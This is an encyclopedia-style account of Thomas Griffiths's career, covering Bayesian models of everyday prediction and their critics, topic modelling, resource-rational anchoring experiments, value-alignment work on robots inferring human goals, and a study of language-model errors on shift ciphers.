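# Thomas L. Griffiths: career and work in computational cognitive science

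## Education and first research with Joshua Tenenbaum, 1998–2005

Thomas L. Griffiths (born about 1978) is an Australian cognitive scientist and a professor of psychology and computer science at Princeton University. He works in computational cognitive science, in which researchers study the mind by testing mathematical and computer models against human behaviour. Griffiths usually starts with an everyday task, such as guessing how long a wait will last or working out what caused an event. He writes the task as a mathematical problem, finds the best solution given the information people have, and checks how close they come to it. Much of the mathematics is probability theory, which computer scientists also use to build programs that learn from data. He has published in both cognitive science and computer science since he was a student.

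### Perth, Stanford and MIT

Griffiths was born in London and moved with his family to Perth, Western Australia, when he was eight. He began programming at about that age on his father's Epson computer. As a teenager he played text-based online role-playing games in which advanced players could reprogram the game's world, and he wrote code to simulate strategies and estimate how likely each outcome was. In the Princeton University profile *Tom Griffiths is decoding intelligence*, he describes the games as "really good training" in computing, probability and statistics.

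He nevertheless enrolled in psychology at the University of Western Australia, with extra classes in philosophy, anthropology and ancient history. He thought psychology still had open mysteries, whereas in a more finished science he would have been filling in the last pieces of someone else's theory. A book for a philosophy class led him back to mathematics. One chapter covered artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from data. Until then, he had not known that anyone used mathematics to describe how minds work. Hutson (2019), in *Of Minds and Machines*, reports that Griffiths brushed up his calculus and linear algebra and joined a computational modelling laboratory.

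Griffiths graduated with honours in 1998. The earliest journal article in his *Curriculum Vitae*, written with the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Michael Kalish and dated 2000, examines how people sort things into categories and why they resist reorganising what they know. He published a paper with Kalish on mental multiplication in 2002, and was still working with both Lewandowsky and Kalish at the end of the decade.

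Griffiths applied to Stanford for his doctorate, hoping to work with Roger Shepard or David Rumelhart. He did not know that both had just retired. Shepard had looked for universal laws in how humans and animals generalise, and Rumelhart was one of the psychologists behind the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. Joshua Tenenbaum, who was about to start at Stanford as a professor, picked out Griffiths's application. Tenenbaum told Hutson that talking to Griffiths "felt like talking to a peer or a colleague". Griffiths made him a magnetic poetry set from the probability terms they kept scrawling on chalkboards.

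Griffiths earned master's degrees in psychology and statistics in 2002. When Tenenbaum moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Griffiths went with him as an exchange scholar and stayed from 2002 to 2004. At the 2003 Neural Information Processing Systems conference, a leading meeting on machine learning, Griffiths shared two student paper prizes. He and Tenenbaum won the prize for natural systems for a study of what looks random to people. He won the prize for synthetic systems with David Blei, Michael Jordan and Tenenbaum for a paper on a method for arranging the topics of documents in a hierarchy. Stanford awarded him a doctorate in 2005 for his dissertation, "Causes, coincidences, and theories". Griffiths and Tenenbaum have continued to work together, and in 2024 they published a textbook with Nick Chater.

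### Bayes' rule and rational analysis

Most of what Griffiths and Tenenbaum did together rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

where the upright bar means "given". P(h) is the prior, the probability a reasoner gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence at hand. P(d | h) is the likelihood: how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(d) is the probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses taken together, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one. The quantity on the left is the posterior, the revised probability.

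Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, a critique from 2012, work through a medical case. Suppose that 1 in 200 men of thirty in some population have lung cancer, and that a blood test comes out positive for 99.5% of people who have the disease and for 1% of people who do not. A man of thirty tests positive. His probability of having cancer is

0.005 × 0.995 / (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.33

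or one in three, because healthy men are so much more numerous that their few false alarms outnumber the true cases. For a lifelong smoker of ninety, with a prior of one in three, the same positive result gives 98%. Most people find this hard. In one survey that the two critics cite, 95 out of 100 doctors gave an answer close to the test's accuracy and apparently ignored the prior.

Psychologists can use the prior to study what a person brings to a problem. Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever, apart from the data, leads a learner to prefer one conclusion over another. The OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, explains that the data enter Bayes' rule only through the likelihood, so the prior must represent everything else, including past experience, a preference for simple explanations, and perhaps innate constraints. A researcher can give people known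 data, record what they conclude, and work out which prior would lead a Bayesian to the same conclusions.

Psychologists had tried before to describe human judgement with Bayes' rule, and had mostly given up. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in the early 1970s that people systematically neglect base rates when they judge probabilities. Shepard revived the idea in 1987 without relying on explicit probability judgements. He used Bayes' rule to derive how any organism ought to generalise from one object to another, and found that humans and other animals generalise in much that way. In 1990 John Anderson turned this into a general method called rational analysis, which explains behaviour by working out the best solution to the problem a mind faces and comparing people with it. Griffiths never got to work under Shepard, but his first major paper with Tenenbaum, in 2001, took up Shepard's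 problem and gave a Bayesian treatment of generalisation. In 2006 Tenenbaum, Griffiths and Charles Kemp wrote that their programme aimed to build models that approximate optimal inference in natural environments and so explain how people generalise successfully from very little data.

### Guessing totals from a single number

*Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) is the plainest example of the method. It came out after Griffiths had moved to Brown University, but its data date from the second half of 2003, when he was at MIT. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to estimate a total from one partial observation, such as how much a film will make altogether if it has taken $40 million so far, or how long a man will live if he is now 60.

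Call the amount seen so far t and the unknown total T. If an observer is equally likely to come across the thing at any point in its course, the likelihood of seeing t is 1/T for every T at least as large as t, and zero for smaller ones. Everything else depends on the prior. Film earnings roughly follow a power law, with many small takings and a few enormous ones, so the prior is proportional to T^(-g) for some positive number g. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives something proportional to T^(-(g+1)). To turn this into a proper probability distribution, divide by its integral from t upwards, which is t^(-g)/g. The posterior is then

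p(T | t) = g × t^g / T^(g+1), for T ≥ t

and the probability that the total exceeds some value m works out as (t/m)^g. A sensible single guess is the median, the value that the total is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Setting (t/m)^g equal to one half and solving gives

m = 2^(1/g) × t

When g = 1, the best guess for the total is twice the amount so far. The astrophysicist Richard Gott had proposed this prior in 1993 for cases where one knows nothing about the kind of thing being predicted. A larger g makes very large totals rarer, so the multiplier is smaller. For real film earnings, g is roughly 1.7 and the multiplier is about 1.5, so a film that has earned $40 million so far should end near $60 million, and one that has earned $6 million should end near $9 million.

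Multiplying a person's current age by a constant would give absurd predictions of life span. A factor of 1.5 would predict that a girl of 10 will die at 15 and her grandfather of 75 at 112. Life spans follow a bell-shaped curve, with a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16. The median guess under such a prior has no simple formula, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum computed it numerically. It stays close to 75 for a man of 18, 39 or 51, starts to climb as his age nears the mean, and is just above his current age if he is very old. A third kind of prior, the Erlang distribution, rises quickly and then tails off exponentially. Under this prior, the best guess adds the same constant to every value of t. Because each kind of prior produces a different pattern of guesses, it would be easy to detect people applying a single rule of thumb to everything.

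The participants were 350 undergraduates, in groups of 208 and 142, who completed a short survey in a booklet of unrelated experiments. Each person answered one question about each of five quantities, with one of five values of t. One question was how long a poem is if a friend reads you her favourite line and says it is line 5. For the true distributions, the researchers used figures from public websites on 5,302 films, 1,000 poems, 619 cake recipes and 126 pharaohs, among others.

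| Quantity | Real distribution | Values of t shown | Median guesses against the Bayesian prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film earnings | Power law | $1, 6, 10, 40, 100 million | Indistinguishable |
| Length of poems | Power law | 2, 5, 12, 32, 67 lines | Indistinguishable |
| Life spans | Bell-shaped | 18, 39, 61, 83, 96 years | Indistinguishable |
| Film running times | Bell-shaped | 30, 60, 80, 95, 110 minutes | Indistinguishable |
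| Terms in the US House | Erlang | 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 years | Indistinguishable |
| Baking times of cakes | Irregular | 10, 20, 35, 50, 70 minutes | Close |
| Reigns of pharaohs | Erlang | 1, 3, 7, 11, 23 years | Right shape, too high |
| Time on hold by telephone | Disputed | 1, 3, 7, 11, 23 minutes | No independent prediction |

The researchers dropped a question about how long marriages last because 52% of the students answered "forever". For the first six rows of the table, they had nothing to adjust because the predictions followed from real-world distributions. Gott's doubling rule did not fit the students' answers when applied to every question.

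The most informative error was in people's predictions about pharaohs' reigns. The correct prediction adds about six and a half years to the reign so far, but people added more. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, about twice the true figure. An Erlang prior with that typical reign adds about twelve years, and it matched the original predictions well. People seem to have known the shape of the distribution, perhaps from modern monarchs, but got its scale wrong. The telephone question is weaker evidence. Researchers disagreed about the real distribution of waiting times, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum fitted a prior to the answers and got a power law with g = 2.43, equivalent to predicting a total wait about a third longer than the wait so far. Because this method assumes that people reason well, it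 can estimate what they believe about waiting times but cannot test their reasoning.

### Crowds or individuals

Each student had given only one guess per quantity, and the close fit appeared in the medians of many students. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued in 2008 that the results could therefore have a much simpler explanation. In their model, MinK, a person remembers a few cases, as few as two, and answers with the smallest one larger than t. If none is larger, the person adds a fixed proportion to t. Someone who remembers deaths at 14 and 36 will give a very different answer about a man of 50 than someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89. But each memory is a draw from the real distribution, so averaging over many people recovers that distribution, and MinK reproduced the 2006 results slightly more precisely than the Bayesian model had.

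Griffiths worked again with his collaborators from Perth to find an answer. In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) had each participant make a long series of guesses about the same quantity, with each new question based on the last answer. After a participant guessed a total of 80, for example, the next t was a random number between 0 and 80. Griffiths and Kalish had proved earlier that such a chain, which they called iterated learning, ends up reproducing the learner's prior whatever the first question was. If the answers already occur with the frequencies of the prior, picking t at random below the last answer and then drawing a new answer from the posterior for that t leaves those frequencies unchanged, so the chain settles there.

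Under MinK, by contrast, once a person's answer is the smaller of two remembered cases, every later t falls at or below it, so the person keeps giving that answer forever. Lewandowsky and colleagues found that individuals' answers supported the Bayesian model and contradicted MinK. The proof assumes that people draw their answers at random from the posterior instead of always reporting its median. The 2006 data provide some support for this assumption, since both the middle and the spread of people's guesses resembled those of the posterior.

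### The charge of just-so stories

Bowers and Davis were not satisfied, and they criticized Bayesian psychology as a whole. They argued that a modeller can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the value placed on each outcome until the model fits whatever people did, and then conclude that people are close to optimal. One of their examples is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. A Bayesian account from 2002 explained it by a prior belief that things tend to move slowly, which has more influence when the visual evidence is poor. Its proponents had no direct evidence for that prior. Other researchers then found that fast objects can look faster at low contrast, and two defenders of the theory pointed out that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit that result too.

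They had a narrower objection to the work on everyday predictions, which was that nobody had tested a serious alternative to the Bayesian account. A student may simply know that people live to about 75, give that answer for anyone much younger, and add a few years for anyone older. These answers would be close to the Bayesian ones, even though the student stores no distribution and multiplies nothing.

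Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had confused a framework with the models people build in it. An experiment can refute a particular Bayesian model but not the Bayesian framework, just as no experiment could refute neural networks as a way of modelling the mind. Scientists keep or drop a framework according to how many good models it yields. The authors agreed that a claim of optimality needs tightly constrained assumptions, and pointed out that the 2006 study met this requirement because its priors came from measured data. They also denied that people literally compute with Bayes' rule, which would take far too long for most realistic problems. They compared their approach to aerodynamics, which explains why a wing has to have certain properties without describing the bird's bones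 and muscles.

Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, found this hard to reconcile with what Bayesians had been publishing, often with "optimal" in the title. They said they had never claimed that Bayesian models had more adjustable parts than other models, only that they were less constrained than their advocates claimed. They also called MinK a straw man in the 2009 comparison, and suspected that the modest version of the theory would have caused much less excitement.

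The critics have a point about the rhetoric, since the abstract of the 2006 paper says that everyday judgements "follow the same optimal statistical principles as perception and memory". But the charge of flexibility hardly applies to the core of that study, where the priors came from public records. It applies to the telephone question and, less strongly, to the second attempt at the pharaohs. The lack of rival accounts is a more serious problem, though the rule about 75 works only for life spans. A student would need other rules for films, cakes and poems, each matched to the real distribution. Most of what Griffiths and Tenenbaum set out to show is that people have such accurate knowledge. Their data could not show how the mind stores and uses that knowledge, a separate question that Griffiths later took up under the name of resource rationality.

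### Sorting documents by subject

During the same years Griffiths applied Bayes' rule to text. "Finding scientific topics", which he published with the psychologist Mark Steyvers in 2004, describes how a computer can sort a large collection of articles by subject when nobody has labelled them. Griffiths and Steyvers started from latent Dirichlet allocation, a model by David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan. In this model a topic is a list of words with a probability for each, and a document is a mixture of topics. A genetics topic gives high probability to "gene" and "sequence", and an article on inherited heart disease might draw half its words from that topic and half from one about the heart. The computer has to infer the topics from the words alone. In principle it can do this with Bayes' rule, but there are far too many ways to assign topics to millions of words to go through them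 all.

Griffiths and Steyvers provided a simple way round this. Their program first gives every word in the collection a random topic. It then visits the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each, favouring topics already assigned to the same word elsewhere and topics already common in the same document. After many passes, words that tend to occur together end up in the same topics. The method is mathematically similar to the chain of guesses in the 2009 experiment, except that a computer draws the answers instead of a person. They ran it on abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the journal that published the paper, and recovered recognisable scientific subjects, including some that were becoming more common over the years and some that were becoming less common. In 2007, with Tenenbaum, they brought the model back to psychology as an account of how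 people represent the meanings of words.

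## Brown and Berkeley, 2005–2018: how people reason with limited time

Griffiths took his first faculty post in 2005, as an assistant professor of cognitive and linguistic sciences at Brown University. In 2006 he moved to the University of California, Berkeley, to teach psychology and cognitive science. He became an associate professor in 2010 and a full professor in 2015. He also directed Berkeley's Institute of Cognitive and Brain Sciences from 2010 until he left in 2018, and in his last year he held a professorship at the university's Miller Institute for Basic Research in Science.

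### The Computational Cognitive Science Lab

At Berkeley, Griffiths ran the Computational Cognitive Science Lab, which applied the methods from his doctoral years to a wider range of problems, including how people sort things into categories, learn what causes what, and pick out words in continuous speech. Griffiths began the work on speech with Mark Johnson, a colleague at Brown, and the two shared a grant after Griffiths left Brown.

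Griffiths and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik studied how children learn about causes. One of their grants, "Rational randomness", was for research on whether children's haphazard exploration could be a sensible way to search through many possible explanations. Griffiths also worked with Michael Kalish, by then at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, on iterated learning, in which each person in a chain teaches the next. Such chains end up reflecting the learners' priors, so some of a language's structure could come from the inductive biases of the people who have passed it down.

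Michael Jordan, who had shared a prize with Griffiths in 2003, worked with him on statistical models in which the number of categories can grow as more data arrive. Griffiths and the computer scientist Dan Klein used probability to reconstruct the words of ancient languages.

Rational analysis identifies the best answer to a problem, but people rarely have time to compute that answer exactly. In 2010 Griffiths, Adam Sanborn and Danielle Navarro compared several step-by-step procedures that could approximate the ideal answer in category learning. Their comparison left open how much approximation a sensible mind should accept.

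### Resource rationality

Griffiths developed his answer, resource rationality, with Falk Lieder, who was a researcher in Zurich when they began and later joined him at Berkeley. Resource rationality means making the best use of limited time and computing power, weighing the time and computation that thinking takes against its benefit. The idea came partly from AI, where Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and others had asked what the best program would be for a machine with a given speed and memory, when the world keeps changing while the machine computes. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Lieder and Griffiths asked the same question about the human brain.

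Their rule is to choose, from the strategies a person is able to carry out, the one with the highest expected benefit minus the expected cost of thinking. In slightly simplified symbols,

h* = argmax over h in H of { E[u(result) | h] − E[cost | h] }

Here H is the set of available strategies, h is one of them, and h* is the best. u(result) is the value of the judgement or decision that a strategy produces, and E is the expected average in a given kind of situation. The cost depends on how long the strategy takes, how much mental capacity it uses, and what else the person could have done with that time and capacity.

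People don't have to solve this equation in their heads, which would take more thought than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and experience have already done most of the searching for good rules, so a person facing a decision can use a simple rule without having to invent it. Even the best available rule on average can give a bad answer in a particular case.

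When two options pay off at random, people tend to choose each in proportion to how often it pays off, although always choosing the better one would earn more. Someone who imagined a single outcome for each decision and acted on it would behave this way. If acting takes at most three times as long as imagining, a single imagined outcome makes the best use of time. When the stakes rise, imagining more outcomes becomes worthwhile, and experiments have found that people choose the better option more consistently as the money at stake increases. This bears on the experiments about everyday predictions because it gives a possible reason for an assumption the 2009 study of repeated guesses had to make, that people draw an answer at random from the posterior instead of working out its middle.

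### Anchoring as a trade-off

The best-known test case is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an exact figure. People gave higher estimates after a high spin, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon.

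Whether people stop adjusting too soon depends on the penalty for another adjustment. In an invented example, a first guess is off by 40, each adjustment halves the error, and each unit of remaining error loses one point. The table shows the total points lost to error and adjustments.

| Adjustments | Error left | Total cost at 2 points per adjustment | Total cost at 6 points per adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
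| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | **22** |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| 4 | 2.5 | **10.5** | 26.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 31.25 |

With a penalty of 2 points per adjustment, it is best to stop after four, with an error of 2.5, because a fifth would reduce the error by only 1.25. With a penalty of 6 points, it is best to stop after two, with an error of 10. In both cases the final estimate is still biased towards the first guess, but more thinking would leave the person worse off. A larger penalty for errors justifies more adjustments. If each unit of error lost the person 2 points and each adjustment lost 6, a third adjustment would reduce the penalty for error by 10 points and be worth making.

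In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (2012), Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman derived this kind of result from a standard method of approximate Bayesian inference. Their imagined reasoner repeatedly proposes a random change to the current estimate and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on how plausible the new value is. The influence of the starting point would vanish if this went on indefinitely, but every step takes time, so the best place to stop comes while some of that influence remains.

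### The bus-stop experiments

If this account is right, people should adjust less when the penalty for taking time is high and more when the penalty for errors is high. Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman tested both predictions in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). In earlier studies of anchoring, researchers could not easily separate the effect of the anchor from people's ignorance of the subject, so these experiments taught people everything they needed to know.

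Each participant read about a commuter who takes the same bus every morning and saw when it had left on ten previous workdays. Participants clicked on a timeline to predict when he would get on the bus, given the timetable and the time he reached the stop. The delays resembled published figures for late buses in Great Britain. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. There was no deadline, but in some rounds participants lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. Everyone made 20 predictions under each of the four combinations of these penalties.

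The researchers recruited 30 people online for the first experiment and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. They gave participants no anchor and instead estimated each person's starting point from the pattern of answers. The typical starting point was a delay of about 7.5 minutes, and people moved an average of 41% of the way from there to the correct time.

For the second experiment they recruited 60 people and excluded 17, nearly all for misunderstanding the task. Before each prediction, participants had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time, which was three minutes after either the first or the second bus was due. The later time raised the average predicted delay from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes. The table shows how far people moved from their starting point towards the correct answer.

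| What cost points | First experiment, no anchor given | Second experiment, anchor given |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

Both experiments fit the prediction. People adjusted most when only errors were penalized, least when only time was penalized, and in between in the other conditions. The second experiment also counts against an earlier claim by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich that people adjust from anchors they produce themselves but not from anchors they are given.

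The program drew each bus's actual departure partly at random, so even a perfect forecaster would have guessed too high for the shortest delays and too low for the longest. The percentages therefore do not show how far people fell short of the best possible answer. The evidence is in the differences between conditions, but many theories would predict the direction of those differences, since people generally take more care when accuracy is rewarded. Lieder and colleagues report that their model also did better than competing models in quantitative comparisons. They acknowledge that testing two levels of each penalty cannot show whether people add adjustments gradually or just switch between a fast way of thinking and a slow one. People also did not follow the incentives perfectly. When time was penalized and errors were not, the best policy was to click anywhere immediately, yet people still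 moved a fifth to a quarter of the way to the right answer.

More recently, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no evidence that people move in one direction away from an anchor. This is a problem for the traditional account, in which people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. It is probably less of a problem for Lieder and Griffiths's model, in which people take random steps that can go in either direction.

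### Too many possible limits

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2020 article with commentaries from other researchers. The main objection came from Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs, who wrote that the theory "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". The limit is time in work on decisions, storage in work on memory, and the number of variables a person can consider in work on reasoning. A researcher who can pick a different limit for each task may always find one that makes the behaviour look optimal. Bowers and Davis had said much the same about priors in 2012, and Bates and his colleagues also warned of "just-so" theorizing.

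They proposed using the amount of information a mental system can carry as the limit in every case. Engineers use the same measure for communication lines. For instance, an observer with a low-capacity visual memory might recall that a picture showed a boy eating an apple but not the finer details.

In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths agreed that identifying people's real limits is a bottleneck and that researchers need a more principled way to do it. They rejected a single measure because some limits, such as lack of time, restrict how much computation a person can do with information, however well it is stored in memory. They also said their method already guards against just-so stories, because it requires researchers to ground the limits they assume in evidence or to test them.

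That requirement works only as well as researchers apply it. Elsewhere in the same reply, Lieder and Griffiths note that their approach gives a modeller two more things to vary than earlier rational models did: the resources a person has and the penalty for using them. They count this as an advantage for explaining how children differ from adults, or how mental illness affects thinking, but it also makes a good fit easier to get. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the bus experiments, because the researchers set the penalties for time and error themselves. It applies more to explanations of everyday biases, where the modeller usually has to estimate the penalty for thinking.

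Other commentators read the theory as a defence of human rationality. Lieder and Griffiths answered that they assume optimality to narrow the search for mental processes, and that the method's success could not prove that people are resource-rational. They had reviewed results suggesting that people are not always resource-rational, including a finding that people gather too much evidence before making simple perceptual decisions. In one study of planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time spent. The 2018 paper had ended with a bolder suggestion, that the anchoring bias "might not be a cognitive bias after all". Lieder, Griffiths and Fred Callaway published a book on the theory in 2026.

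### Robots that learn what people want

Human limits also matter when designing machines to learn people's goals by watching them. A machine designed on the assumption that people always do what is best for them will treat every mistake as a preference. This is one difficulty in value alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals of the people it serves.

In 2015 and 2016 Griffiths worked on "Value alignment and moral metareasoning", a project led by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Griffiths and Russell had shared a small university grant on human inductive inference with Jordan as early as 2006. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded the 2015–2016 project. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, puts the institute's recommended funding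 at $342,727. Griffiths lists $110,883, which was probably his share.

Cancer is the project summary's example of the first problem. An AI system should not take humanity's failure to cure the disease as a sign that people do not care. The second problem concerns the machine's own limits, since it has to weigh the time it spends working out the right thing to do against the need to act. Reasoning about how much to reason is called "metareasoning". Both problems are questions about resource rationality, applied first to the person and then to the machine.

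In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $5,555,550 over five years to set up the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, with Russell as its head. Griffiths was one of seven co-principal investigators and collaborators, and the only one from a psychology department. The planned topics included what computational limitations and human inconsistency imply for the study of people's values.

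The main paper Griffiths co-wrote in this collaboration, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), builds on a game that Russell and three colleagues described in 2016. In the game, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. The robot has to infer the goal from what she does, and she has a reason to act in a way that helps it to. Russell's group had shown how to find the best pair of strategies for perfectly rational players who can coordinate before they start. Ordinary people meet neither condition, so Fisac, Gates and colleagues replaced the ideal player with a model of human behaviour from psychology.

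They borrowed from a study of teaching that Griffiths had published with Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman in 2014. A good teacher chooses examples by considering what the learner will conclude from them, and a learner who knows this can conclude more. Fisac and colleagues gave the person the teacher's part. Write θ for her goal and a for something she might do. The probability that she does it is

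P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, θ))

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and Q is how well the pair can expect to do if she takes that action, given the current situation and what the robot believes so far. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality. The robot then applies Bayes' rule, with her behaviour as the likelihood:

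new belief in θ ∝ P(a | θ) × old belief in θ

The two formulas depend on each other because an action's value to the person depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation depends on that value. The researchers solved the problem by working backwards from the end of the task, looking at each step for a choice rule and an interpretation that agreed.

They demonstrated the method in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. In one scenario, the person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad, and she cannot or will not tell it. On her second turn, she waits. A robot that interprets her actions literally assumes she behaves as if it already knew the recipe. It learns little from the pause, since she might be leaving the spinach to the robot. A robot that expects her to be informative reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added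 the spinach.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the robot initially estimates a 20% chance that she wants soup, and a 60% chance that she would pause if she did. If it estimates a 50% chance that she would pause if she wanted salad, her pause raises the probability of soup only to 23%. If it puts that chance at 5%, the probability of soup rises to 75%.

With four possible recipes and β set to 5, the pair made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under the standard method, in which the person ignores what the robot is inferring. The standard method reached only 71% even with a perfectly rational person. When the person was very erratic (β = 1), both methods did badly, at 29% and 24%.

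The tests used a simulated person who behaved exactly as the robot assumed she would, so the 97% shows what is possible if the psychological model is right. She also knew what the robot believed, or could work it out. Fisac and colleagues point out that two players can settle on incompatible conventions, such as whether pressing a blue button means a request for the blue object or the red one, and that the calculation becomes impractical for large problems. Their simulated person also makes mistakes only at random, so a robot with this model could not allow for systematic errors such as anchoring and many of the others that resource rationality tries to explain. The researchers named more realistic models of people as a direction for future work. The paper won a Blue Sky award at the 2017 International Symposium on Robotics Research.

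### Honours

Griffiths had won a prize as the best student in arts, law and economics at the University of Western Australia, and two teaching awards at Stanford. In 2006 *IEEE Intelligent Systems* magazine put him on its list of ten young AI researchers to watch. In 2009 he received a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for promising junior faculty, and the William K. Estes Early Career Award of the Society for Mathematical Psychology. In 2010 he received a Sloan Research Fellowship in computer science and the Young Investigator Award of the Society of Experimental Psychologists.

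Griffiths received the Janet Taylor Spence Award from the Association for Psychological Science in 2011, early-career awards from the American Psychological Association and the Psychonomic Society in 2012, and another from the Federation of Associations in Behavioral and Brain Sciences in 2014. The University of California listed him among the 2017 Guggenheim Fellows.

Griffiths had already left for Princeton when the National Academy of Sciences gave him one of its two Troland Research Awards for 2019, which go to experimental psychologists no older than 40. The academy cited "his research into how people and machines make decisions" (Fuller-Wright, 2019). Papers he co-wrote have also won prizes at leading machine-learning conferences, most recently in 2022 and 2025. By January 2026, Google Scholar listed more than 84,000 citations of his work and an h-index of 126, meaning that 126 of his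 publications had each been cited at least 126 times.

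## Princeton since 2018: comparing human minds with language models

Princeton University hired Griffiths in 2018, in the first joint appointment between its psychology and computer science departments. He became the Henry R. Luce Professor of Information Technology, Consciousness, and Culture, and his laboratory kept its Berkeley name. At Berkeley he had mostly used ideas from computer science to explain people, but since moving he has increasingly also studied AI systems with methods that psychologists developed for people. Most of this work is on language models, which developers train to predict text and use in chatbots.

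### Three human limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) asked what distinguishes human intelligence from that of machines, rather than from that of other animals. He extended rational analysis from single problems to what all the problems people face have in common, and named three limits: people have short lives, each person has one brain of fixed capacity, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

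A person has well under a million hours to learn. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned from more than 400 billion words and pieces of words. Griffiths calculated that someone speaking 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to say that much. Because people learn from so little data, they need strong inductive biases, whereas engineers can often improve a model by collecting more data. Griffiths notes that the comparison is inexact because evolution did some of our learning before we were born, and he likens evolution to the long first stage of a language model's training.

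Griffiths illustrates limited computation with the Rubik's cube. Computer calculations have shown that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little pattern, and listing them takes a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They work through subgoals, such as finishing one side, using memorised sequences, and their method fits in a short booklet. Applying resource rationality to the whole species, Griffiths sees subgoals as a consequence of scarce computation, since a machine with enough of it could plan the entire solution.

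People cannot copy knowledge directly, so they talk, teach, write and set up institutions such as scientific journals. Machines can copy what they have learned to one another, so they need none of this. Griffiths concluded that AI systems would have a different "flavor" of intelligence and would resemble people mainly where they face the same limits, as a space probe does when it has to make its own decisions with little power and a slow connection to Earth.

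Superhuman performance does not count against this argument, because Griffiths assumed that machines would achieve it. A program that beats every Go player, or proves a theorem that no mathematician could, may have used far more experience and computation than any person has. His argument has more difficulty accounting for machines with human habits they should not need. Chatbots explain things in fluent language, and many now work through a problem in steps. The 2020 argument does not establish why. They may have picked up these habits from text written by people who had all three limits. The steps may instead be a sign that the machines are short of computation too, which would fit the theory well.

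### Embers of autoregression

If human intelligence reflects the problems people have to solve, a language model's behaviour should reflect the problem it had to solve in training. That problem is autoregression, producing text one piece at a time by predicting each piece from those before it. Griffiths and four colleagues tested this idea on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). They compare the models' weaknesses to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs. They added three more models in the journal version (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024).

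They derived their main prediction from Bayes' rule. A language model has to find a probable output for a given input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term is the prior, which here means how probable the output is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. When a task has only one right answer, the likelihood, P(input | output), should be zero for every other answer, so the prior should make no difference. But a neural network's estimates are seldom exactly zero, so the model can still prefer a wrong answer if it is much more probable as text than the right one.

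The researchers' main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". People use this version online to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. In the correct decoding of one test sentence, some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 answered that they "were changed". In the cipher, the two words are "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by one letter.

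Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the model's estimates give "punagrq" a likelihood of 0.9 if the word is "chanted" and 0.02 if it is "changed", but "changed" is 100 times as probable in such a sentence. The comparison is then

0.9 × 1 against 0.02 × 100, or 0.9 against 2

and the wrong word wins by more than two to one. If the 0.02 had been zero, "chanted" would have won whatever the prior. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that language models carry out this calculation, only that their errors should look as if they did.

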